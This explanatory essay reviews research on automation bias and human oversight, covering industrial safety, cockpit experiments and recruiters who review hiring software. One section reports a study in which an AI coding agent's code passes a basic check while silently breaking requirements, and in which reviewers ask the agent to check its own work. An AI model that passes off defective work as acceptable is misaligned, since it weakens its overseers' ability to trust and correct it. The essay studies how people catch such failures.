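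Other robots make harmless mistakes because the things they handle vary too much. Tesla set out to automate much of Model 3 assembly but gave up part of the plan in 2018. That May, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors about a robot that placed fibreglass mats on battery packs. The robot often failed to pick up the soft material or put it in the wrong place, and the line kept stopping. People did the job far better. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise and stopped using them. Workers could easily see each failed pick, but Tesla discovered that the task was unnecessary only after someone questioned the design.

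### How much time a person has

A reviewer can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

A robot arm moving at two metres a second reaches a worker half a metre away in a quarter of a second. A colleague needs about that long just to react to a signal they are expecting, and longer to recognise a danger and reach a stop button. Better training won't make the colleague fast enough, so the plant has to keep people away from the moving arm or make the arm stop by itself.

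A guard, such as a fence, keeps people away from the robot. An interlock makes one action depend on another, so a switch on the fence's gate can cut power to the robot whenever the gate opens. Maintenance is a weak point because a technician may need the robot switched on to test its sensors. Plants can then limit the arm to a slow speed and give the technician a switch that stops it immediately when released.

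Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems for the same purpose. Each has its own sensor, logic and valve or switch, so a fault in the normal controls doesn't also disable the protection. The furnace at Texas City had an automatic trip that closed the fuel valve if too little liquid was flowing through. The tower had relief valves against excess pressure, but nothing that automatically stopped the feed when the liquid rose too high. An independent sensor connected to the feed valve could have stopped the feed hours before the explosion.

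The sensor would have had to work, of course, and the tower's second alarm shows that a safety device can fail without anyone noticing. One remedy is to install three sensors and act when at least two agree. If each has a 1% chance of failing to respond when needed, the chance that two or more fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. This assumes that the sensors fail independently. If the same residue clogs all three, the real risk is much higher.

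Automatic protection also gives false alarms, which can be expensive when they shut down a plant, so people may work around it. Operators at Texas City habitually kept the tower fuller than the procedure allowed, partly because losing flow from the tower would shut down the furnace and end the startup. Someone has to review such habits, test the sensors and decide whether a plant may start with a known fault.

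People had the most time to prevent the explosion before the startup began. By 10 March, almost two weeks earlier, people at the refinery knew that the transmitter needed repair. On the day of the explosion, the tower was overfilling for more than three hours without the operators knowing. By the time they heard over the radio that the drum was overflowing, they could do very little. They started shutting off the furnace fuel about 15 seconds later, and the valve closed five seconds before the explosion.

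People can review automated inspections more slowly than the production line runs. A camera may check several parts a second, but the rejected ones can wait in a bin until an inspector is free. If the factory holds each batch before shipping, inspectors can also sample the parts that passed. A missed defect becomes urgent only when the part is shipped or built into a more expensive product.

### What is different in hiring

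Production gives faster feedback than hiring. A badly made part may jam the next machine within a minute, fail a test the same afternoon, or be returned by a customer a year later. The manufacturer can trace the part to its batch and investigate why the inspection camera passed it. Employers seldom get such feedback about the applicants they rejected.

Inspectors can also test their equipment by sending a part with a measured crack past the camera every morning. Similarly, a recruiter can send an invented CV through the screening software and see whether it advances. This works for clear requirements, such as a licence, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether the same CV deserves an interview. Production measurements can also be wrong. At Texas City, the operators had an incorrect reading of the liquid level, even though it was given to the nearest percent.

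Hiring mistakes also do a different kind of harm from production mistakes. A wrong rejection can keep someone out of a career, and software used by many employers may wrongly reject the same person repeatedly. But a wrong rejection doesn't crush or burn anyone, and an employer can reverse it until the job is filled. Hiring software therefore doesn't need to act before a person can respond. An employer can hold 360 rejections for two days while a recruiter checks them, and the main drawback is the time the recruiter spends.

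## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Reviewers may check very little even when they have plenty of time. A recruiter with two days to go through 360 rejections may confirm most of them without opening a file, and an inspector may glance at a tray of parts that the camera has passed and send it on. Psychologists mostly explain such lapses by what people pay attention to. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists other causes too, including tiredness, workload, training, how the screen presents information, and whether the reviewer has to answer for the outcome.

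Many of the best-known experiments used simulated cockpits, where people steer and watch gauges under time pressure. Vu and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to office work. The findings probably apply better to a control room operator than to a recruiter, who can stop and think.

### Attention goes to other work

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs to do at once on a simulated flight display. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. A computer detected and corrected most of the malfunctions, and participants had ten seconds to catch each of the others.

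For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For everyone else, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the computer missed the same number of malfunctions in both groups, but the variable-reliability group caught far more of them. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the average rates as 82% for variable reliability and 33% for constant reliability. The researchers turned off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

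In another test by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. People can evidently see a drifting gauge, so in the three-task version they must have been attending to something else.

People can use the attention they withdraw from an automated task for their other work. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of the three tasks completely, and participants did better at some of the remaining ones. But they noticed only 50% of the irregularities that the researchers had built into the automated task when it was tracking, 40% when it was gauge monitoring and 25% when it was fuel management. An employer who buys screening software so that recruiters can spend more time on interviews makes the same trade-off between better interviews and noticing problems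 in the screening.

People may stop checking even a system that is often wrong if its reliability stays constant. When reliability was constant, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people monitored a computer that caught 87.5% of malfunctions and one that caught 56.25%. They suggest that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and keep that view while its behavior stays the same. On this account, a system that never changes is as risky as one that is nearly always right. The groups were small, however, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

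The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, and to supervise the computer as well because it was not completely reliable. Participants may have neglected the computer partly because they were following these instructions.

Parasuraman and Manzey combine these findings in their 2010 review, arguing that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come from where people direct their attention. How ready a person is to rely on a system depends on its reliability and consistency and on the person's own attitudes. When other tasks compete for attention, someone who is ready to rely on the system looks less at the original data. Usually nothing bad follows, which makes the person more ready to rely on it, while a failure with visible consequences makes them less ready.

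If this account is right, complacency should build up faster in recruitment offices than in factories. Employers seldom find out about wrong rejections, so each week without a reported mistake looks to recruiters like more evidence that the software works.

### The output takes the place of the search

A reviewer can also treat a system's output as the answer instead of as one piece of evidence among several. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often this happens. She published the same results with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

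Eighty students flew eight short trials on a flight simulator. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered a red zone. All of them had the map and gauges, and half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong advice but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice for another six.

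Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). These misses are omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%) even though the map or gauges contradicted the aid. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

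The aid still helped overall. The table shows the average number of events each student handled correctly, with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it didn't. If they behaved the same way with a worse aid, the overall gain would disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five. Omission and commission errors therefore don't justify removing a good system, but they can make a mediocre one worse than having no system.

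Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the errors. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but the students guessed that it was about 81% and 82% reliable. They followed it even though they thought it was wrong nearly one time in five. They also didn't obviously spend the saved effort elsewhere, because their tracking was no better than the other students' and they rated the work as equally hard. This fits poorly with an explanation based purely on attention, in which people neglect one task to do another.

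Two explanations remain for the commission errors. A person may act on the system's message without looking at anything else, or may look at the gauges but give them too little weight. Similarly, a recruiter who sees a score of 34 may reject the applicant without opening the CV. Opening it prevents that mistake, but the recruiter may still read it looking for reasons why the score is low.

The participants were students earning course credit, and missing a waypoint put nobody in danger. Pilots and plant operators have more reason to be careful. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

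The second part of that conclusion is too sweeping. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. Training can teach a person to compare a message with the gauges before acting on it, but when the system misses a problem, no message prompts the comparison. A course that teaches recruiters to question low scores may help the low-scoring applicants they see, but it doesn't prompt them to look for applicants the software never showed them.

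The same researchers found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second signature on a rejection is therefore weak evidence that anyone looked for a mistake.

### Rare faults are easy to miss

Even attentive inspectors with no software to rely on will miss many defects if defects are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

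Someone searching a picture for a target has to decide when to give up. If very few pictures contain the target, giving up early is nearly always right, and people learn to stop sooner. Hasty key presses may also explain some of the missed targets. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, they missed far fewer rare targets. Wolfe's group later found that with more demanding pictures, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

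Automation can make the problem worse by leaving fewer faults for people to find. The inspection station's camera catches 9 of the 10 defective parts in every 1,000. Without the camera, an inspector would see one defect in every 100 parts. An inspector who rechecks only the parts the camera has passed is looking for one defect in about 970. A better camera makes the remaining defects rarer still, and probably harder to see, since they are the ones the camera missed.

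Errors are less rare in the earlier hiring example, where one in twelve rejected files belonged to a suitable applicant. Applying Wolfe's miss rates to hiring would be a guess, though, because judging whether someone can do a job is a different task from spotting a wrench in a picture.

### When a check costs more than it seems to be worth

Reviewers may also skip checks because checking is work and the machine's answer is free. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a small mathematical model of this choice. A candidate is either good or bad, and *p* is the probability of a good one before anyone has looked. A machine gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high signals and bad ones low signals, according to the probability densities

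f(s | good) = a·s^(a−1) and f(s | bad) = a·(1 − s)^(a−1).

The number *a* is the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal is pure noise, and as *a* grows it comes closer to revealing the truth. After seeing the signal, the reviewer uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the candidate is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)].

A reviewer gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Checking subtracts *C* but, by assumption, always reveals the truth, so a reviewer who checks ends up with 1 − *C*. If hiring the candidate is correct with probability *P*, a reviewer who relies on the machine without checking can expect *P* from hiring and 1 − *P* from rejecting. Checking is worthwhile only if both values are below 1 − *C*, so *P* must lie between *C* and 1 − *C*.

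Suppose half the candidates are good and a check costs 0.2. At a precision of 2, the formula for P reduces to *s*, so the reviewer checks every candidate with a signal between 0.2 and 0.8. Signals are spread evenly at this precision, so the reviewer checks 60% of candidates. The reviewer follows the machine on the other 40% and is wrong on a tenth of those, or 4% of all candidates. At a precision of 5, P reaches 0.8 at a signal of only 0.59, and the reviewer checks fewer than 6% of candidates.

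| Precision *a* | Accuracy of machine alone | Share of candidates checked | Combined accuracy | Combined accuracy if checks are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.960 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 39% | 0.957 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 5.7% | 0.988 | 0.98 |

A machine with a precision of 2.5 is better than one with a precision of 2. But even when the reviewer's checks are perfect, the reviewer and machine together do slightly worse with the better machine, because the reviewer stops checking some candidates on whom it is still fairly often wrong. Combined accuracy is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the machine alone is right about 80% of the time, and it rises again as the machine improves further.

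The perfect score in the first row depends on the assumption that checking always finds the truth, which no recruiter can do by reading a CV. The last column assumes that one check in ten gives the wrong answer. Checking is then less useful, so the reviewer checks only when P is between 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy still falls at first, from 0.90 to 0.87, but it has almost recovered when precision reaches 2.5 and is well above 0.90 when precision reaches 5. Dell'Acqua also expects this pattern and describes the curve for imperfect checks as J-shaped instead of U-shaped.

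The dip is small in both versions, and the reviewer and machine together always do at least as well as the machine alone. But in the model, a firm can pay for more accurate software and get no better decisions, or slightly worse ones, because its reviewers respond by checking less. Dell'Acqua also tested this prediction on 181 professional recruiters.

### Whether checking rarely is a mistake

The reviewers in this model are behaving sensibly. Their accuracy minus the penalty for checking rises from 0.80 at a precision of 1 to 0.84, 0.88 and 0.98 in the other rows. A better machine always leaves them better off, even when their decisions get slightly less accurate.

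In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a similar objection to research on complacency. NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines complacency by an "unjustified assumption" that the system is in a satisfactory state. Showing that an assumption is unjustified requires knowing how often the person should have looked, and Moray and Inagaki argued that the experiments hadn't established this. Someone who divides attention well among several instruments will look least at the one that seldom needs checking. Sooner or later that instrument will fail while the person is looking elsewhere, so a missed failure doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

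The objection is reasonable on a production line. If one in 1,000 parts that the camera passes is defective, and each defective part that gets through costs the factory €200, rechecking a part saves at most 20 cents on average. Half a minute of an inspector's time at €30 an hour costs 25 cents, so rechecking every part would lose money even if the inspector never missed a defect.

The 1992 experiment partly answers Moray and Inagaki. Participants had the same competing tasks and, on average, the same number of failures to catch, whether their computer's reliability was constant or changing. Those with changing reliability caught four-fifths of the failures, while those with constant reliability caught a third. If the first group divided their attention sensibly, the second probably checked too little. Moray and Inagaki could answer that an erratic machine deserves closer watching than a steady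 one. It is harder to explain why people whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than those whose computer missed two, since a sensible observer would check the less reliable computer more often. In later process-control simulations, researchers could list the readings that a full check required, and operators often skipped some of them.

A second reply is that a right decision may matter more to the employer, and certainly matters more to the applicant, than it does to the reviewer. Dell'Acqua's reviewer weighs the effort of a check against the value that the reviewer personally places on a right decision. Suppose a wrong decision matters five times as much to the employer as to the reviewer. Relative to the importance of the decision, the effort of a check is then 0.04 for the employer, compared with 0.2 for the reviewer. At a precision of 5, the employer would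 want the reviewer to check 15% of candidates, which would cut errors from 1.2% to 0.3% of decisions, but the reviewer would check 5.7%. To the employer, this looks like complacency, although the reviewer has made no error of reasoning.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong before they can decide how often to check it, and they find out by checking. Dell'Acqua's reviewers know the machine's precision, but a real inspector knows at best what it was when someone last tested it. If the lens has since become dirty, rechecking one part in a thousand is no longer the right rate, but an inspector who rechecks so few parts may take weeks to notice the change. Some checks are therefore worth making even if they catch too few errors to justify the effort, because they show whether the error rate has changed.

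So opening only one rejected file in twenty doesn't by itself show that a recruiter is complacent. To judge that, one would have to know roughly how many of the rejections are wrong, how much harm a wrong rejection does, and how likely the recruiter is to recognise one.

### When people trust the system too little

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive errors more readily when a person made them.

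Algorithm aversion and complacency are compatible, because people in the two lines of research learned about the system's errors in different ways. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the model's errors and then asked whether they wanted to use it. In the cockpit experiments, people had to find the errors themselves while they were busy. A reviewer may therefore rely on a system for months and then stop trusting it after one embarrassing mistake. Both attitudes may have little to do with the system's actual error rate.

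False alarms are the usual source of distrust in factories. Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, attributes much of the neglect of automated systems to alarms that go off when nothing is wrong. Designers often cause this by setting the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. The inspection station described earlier rejects 9 defective and about 20 sound parts in every 1,000, so just over two-thirds of its rejections are wrong. If the factory improves its process until only one part in 1,000 is defective, the same camera with the same settings will reject about 20 sound parts for each defective one, and about 95% of its rejections will be wrong.

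An inspector can trust a camera too little when it rejects a part and too much when it passes one. If the camera rejects twenty sound parts for every bad one, the inspector will probably start to clear rejected parts quickly, and may put the bad one back on the line. The same inspector may never question a part that the camera has passed, because missed defects turn up later and somewhere else.

In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust can only help, because a reviewer who underrates the machine checks more often and every check gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming perfect checks rules out cases in which the machine is more accurate than the person. In the version where checks are right 90% of the time, a machine with a precision of 5 would be right 97% of the time on its own. A reviewer convinced that this machine is guessing would check every candidate and be right only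 90% of the time.

Distrust doesn't always produce more careful work. Dell'Acqua cites his earlier research with colleagues, which found that mistrust may lead people to put in less effort with an AI partner than with a human one. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people who worked with a far more capable system felt they contributed too little, and they intervened more often than necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that attempts to prevent automation bias could have a similar effect by teaching reviewers to discount the system's output even when it is right. Overriding correct results can cost the employer money and harm applicants.

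### Supervising an AI agent

AI agents can now plan and carry out a whole task from a short request, leaving the person to review the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people supervise agents that write computer code in *Looks Fine to Me*. They chose programming because researchers can establish whether a program is right.

Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the other two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

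Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

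In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra check couldn't have revealed the defect. They reran the example supplied with the task, or asked the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would miss this defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the code would return the full charge.

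In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they failed to see what it meant. Dissanayake and colleagues observed both possibilities that Skitka's experiment left open, since some people never looked at the evidence that mattered and others saw it but misread it. A recruiter who asks the screening software to explain a low score and accepts the explanation is doing much the same as a programmer who asks the agent to check its own code.

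Programmers who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that being familiar with screening software doesn't make up for not knowing the job the applicants would do.

The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular AI users about when they stop checking its work. Some stopped deliberately, when a task was unimportant or they were short of time. One described stopping after earlier successes: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realized they had stopped checking only when something went visibly wrong.

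The experiment offers tentative evidence that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true difference could be much smaller. If this result holds up, a single success undoes most of the effect of a failure, and a reviewer who catches one bad rejection may soon be no more careful than before.

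The agent in this experiment was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than a system that is usually right. But the participants couldn't see half of those errors, so the agent may have seemed right to them most of the time. They also worked on short exercises with no consequences, and one said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Professional programmers working on their own products might do better, or might do worse after months in which the agent rarely failed.

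After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly because they had become used to the exercise. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They made extra checks about as often as before, but they recognised the defect in 54% of the cases, up from 31%.

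## How well do recruiters correct hiring software?

Studies of people who review hiring recommendations give mixed results. In one experiment, people choosing candidates for interview copied the software's racial preferences almost exactly. In another, professional recruiters with a fairly accurate tool did worse than the tool would have alone. But at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the software recommended.

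The studies also measure two kinds of correction. Recruiters can correct a wrong decision about one applicant, but researchers can measure this only if they know how good the applicant is. Recruiters can also offset a preference for one group, which researchers can measure by comparing selection rates. Most of the studies below look at group balance because it is so hard to determine how good an applicant is.

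### When the software prefers one group

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people pass on racial bias in software recommendations. The 528 participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Not all of them were recruiters, and the largest group (39.2%) said they had a little experience of hiring or managing employees.

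Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The jobs covered 16 occupations, half well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper). Four of the candidates were equally suitable men. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Participants could tell the men's race from their names and from memberships such as an Asian student union. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In the remaining rounds, participants had left out one of the four suitable men, so someone with no racial preference would leave out a White man half the time.

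Each participant did one round without recommendations, then three rounds with them in random order. Neutral recommendations were for one candidate from each group, while severely biased ones were for both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates, then simulated recommendations that favoured either White candidates or the other group at those rates. The table shows how often the software and the participants favoured the White candidates.

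| Recommendations | Software, well-paid jobs | Participants, well-paid jobs | Software, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
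| Severely anti-White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the software's. When it was severe, they resisted a little, but still chose both recommended candidates about 85% to 91% of the time. They followed the software whichever way its racial bias ran, so their own racial preferences can't explain the result.

The four candidates in this task were equally suitable, so participants could follow the software's recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. Doing so to break a tie wasn't necessarily careless, but it does harm when thousands of ties are broken the same way. The experiment therefore shows that human review is a poor defence against bias between similar candidates, though it didn't test what people would do if the software recommended someone clearly worse.

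A low opinion of the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the software was severely biased against them. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its findings need a separate test.

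Professionals in a larger European experiment followed the software much less. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Half worked in human resources (HR) and half in banking. Each person chose between two applicants 12 times, with the HR professionals deciding whom to hire and the bankers deciding whom to lend to.

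The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and then played a game about repaying a loan. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more of the sums. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education and income, and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview, but no CVs.

A third of the professionals made their decisions without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

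Neither tool had much influence on individual choices. Even when the AI gave one applicant a good grade and the other a bad one, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either tool, but on average they earned no more than the people without AI.

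The tools still changed which groups did well. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but it didn't reduce their bias by nationality. The generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

A weak influence can have this effect because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Suppose an AI prefers the man in nine out of ten pairs of a man and a woman, and people choose its favourite 55% of the time. Men then win

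0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 54%

of the pairs and women 46%. People who override the software nearly half the time have still let in some of its bias, because their overrides have little to do with whether it was biased in that case.

The professionals' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, also affected their choices, about equally with either AI or with no AI. A fair tool therefore doesn't cancel out its user's preferences. Kaya and Bogers describe a similar finding from 2019 by Andi Peng and colleagues, who had people assess lists of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias for some professions, but not for others in which people had strong preferences of their own.

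Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even those that conflicted with their own view of fairness. They were happy to let AI analyse data but less willing to let it guide decisions, and they trusted it least to judge an applicant's softer qualities. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the profession, but their answers suggest that some reviewers would leave a biased decision in place if they thought their employer wanted it.

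### When a recommendation is wrong

Dell'Acqua could check each decision against a right answer. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job, and asked them to judge maths ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test. A decision was correct if the recruiter invited someone above a set level or turned down someone below it. The recruiters charged $40.25 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

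He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and only the other 32 counted. The main results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each tool.

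| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua has weak evidence for his conclusion that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools "fell asleep at the wheel" and did worse than those with the weaker one. His model, in which people check less as a machine improves, predicts this result, but the two groups' shares of correct decisions differ by one percentage point. If the tools had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52).

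The confidence-weighted measure gives more support to the claim that recruiters decide better with a weaker tool. It awards 10 points for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one when the recruiter is extremely confident. Recruiters with the weaker tool scored 0.21 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis accounts for, so the evidence for this small difference is borderline.

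The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those without it. The result could equally mean that a mediocre tool makes people work longer, perhaps because they have to weigh advice they don't fully trust. The number of clicks, a measure of how much of each application they opened, didn't differ significantly.

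Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker tool's benefit to more experienced recruiters. The tool raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among recruiters who reported considerable HR experience and by 0.4 points among the rest. The estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between the groups.

Popular accounts have overstated the result. In the table, recruiters with high-quality AI were right slightly more often than recruiters without AI, but Ethan Mollick wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

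Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same experiment. By his reading, recruiters were right about 72% of the time unaided, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. If they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI, they would have been right 85% of the time. Their overrides lowered their accuracy by about ten points, so he would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The results for the perfect tool support his view. Recruiters were told that it had been right in more than 99% of cases, yet they still made the wrong decision on about 15% of applications, which they could only do by overriding it.

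Collins also doubts that the gap between the two imperfect tools would appear in a second experiment. Recruiters read in their instructions that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have affected them, as could the percentages. He suggests mixing the descriptions in a new experiment to find out which part people respond to. If the wording matters, an employer might keep recruiters alert by describing a good tool more modestly.

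One of the experiment's own figures is also puzzling. Dell’Acqua reports that recruiters followed the weaker AI in about 53% of cases. A recruiter who ignored that AI completely, and whose mistakes had nothing to do with its mistakes, would still agree with it about

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61%

of the time. To agree with it only 53% of the time and still be right in 75% of cases, recruiters would have had to catch nearly all of its mistakes. That seems too good for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the figure may measure something other than simple agreement.

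Recruiters did not make detectably better decisions with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. The stronger claim, that better AI makes recruiters' decisions worse, rests on a borderline result. These findings don't justify buying a less accurate tool, because an employer who always followed the 85% accurate tool would have done about as well as the recruiters who used the perfect tool.

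Collins's advice depends on knowing how accurate the tool is. The experiment could measure this because it had a maths score for every applicant, and maths was the only thing that counted. An employer filling a real vacancy wants several qualities and usually has no such score for any of them, so it can't tell whether its software is right 85% of the time or 65%.

### Whether warnings and reminders help

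Telling reviewers to watch out for errors would be a simple way to improve checking. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a dashboard that showed participants an AI's analysis of job applicants. One group received general information about the system. A second group also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision.

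People who had been warned about errors checked the information more thoroughly and thought their decisions were better. Telling people that they were responsible had no such effect. This was unexpected, because making people responsible for accuracy had reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Perhaps people choosing applicants already assume that the choice is their responsibility, while a warning about errors gives them a specific reason to look at the data.

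Kupfer and colleagues also found that participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a warning increases checking than that it improves choices.

A warning about discrimination seems to be harder to act on. The European professionals knew that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, but they followed it as often as the fair one. Although bias against a group seldom shows in a single application, these professionals could see how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade and could have disregarded the points for gender. The results suggest that few did so consistently.

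Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of reminder, an implicit association test. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and the others took it afterwards. In such a test, people sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and differences in their reaction times indicate how closely they associate, for example, White people with high status. Some employers use these tests in training on unconscious bias.

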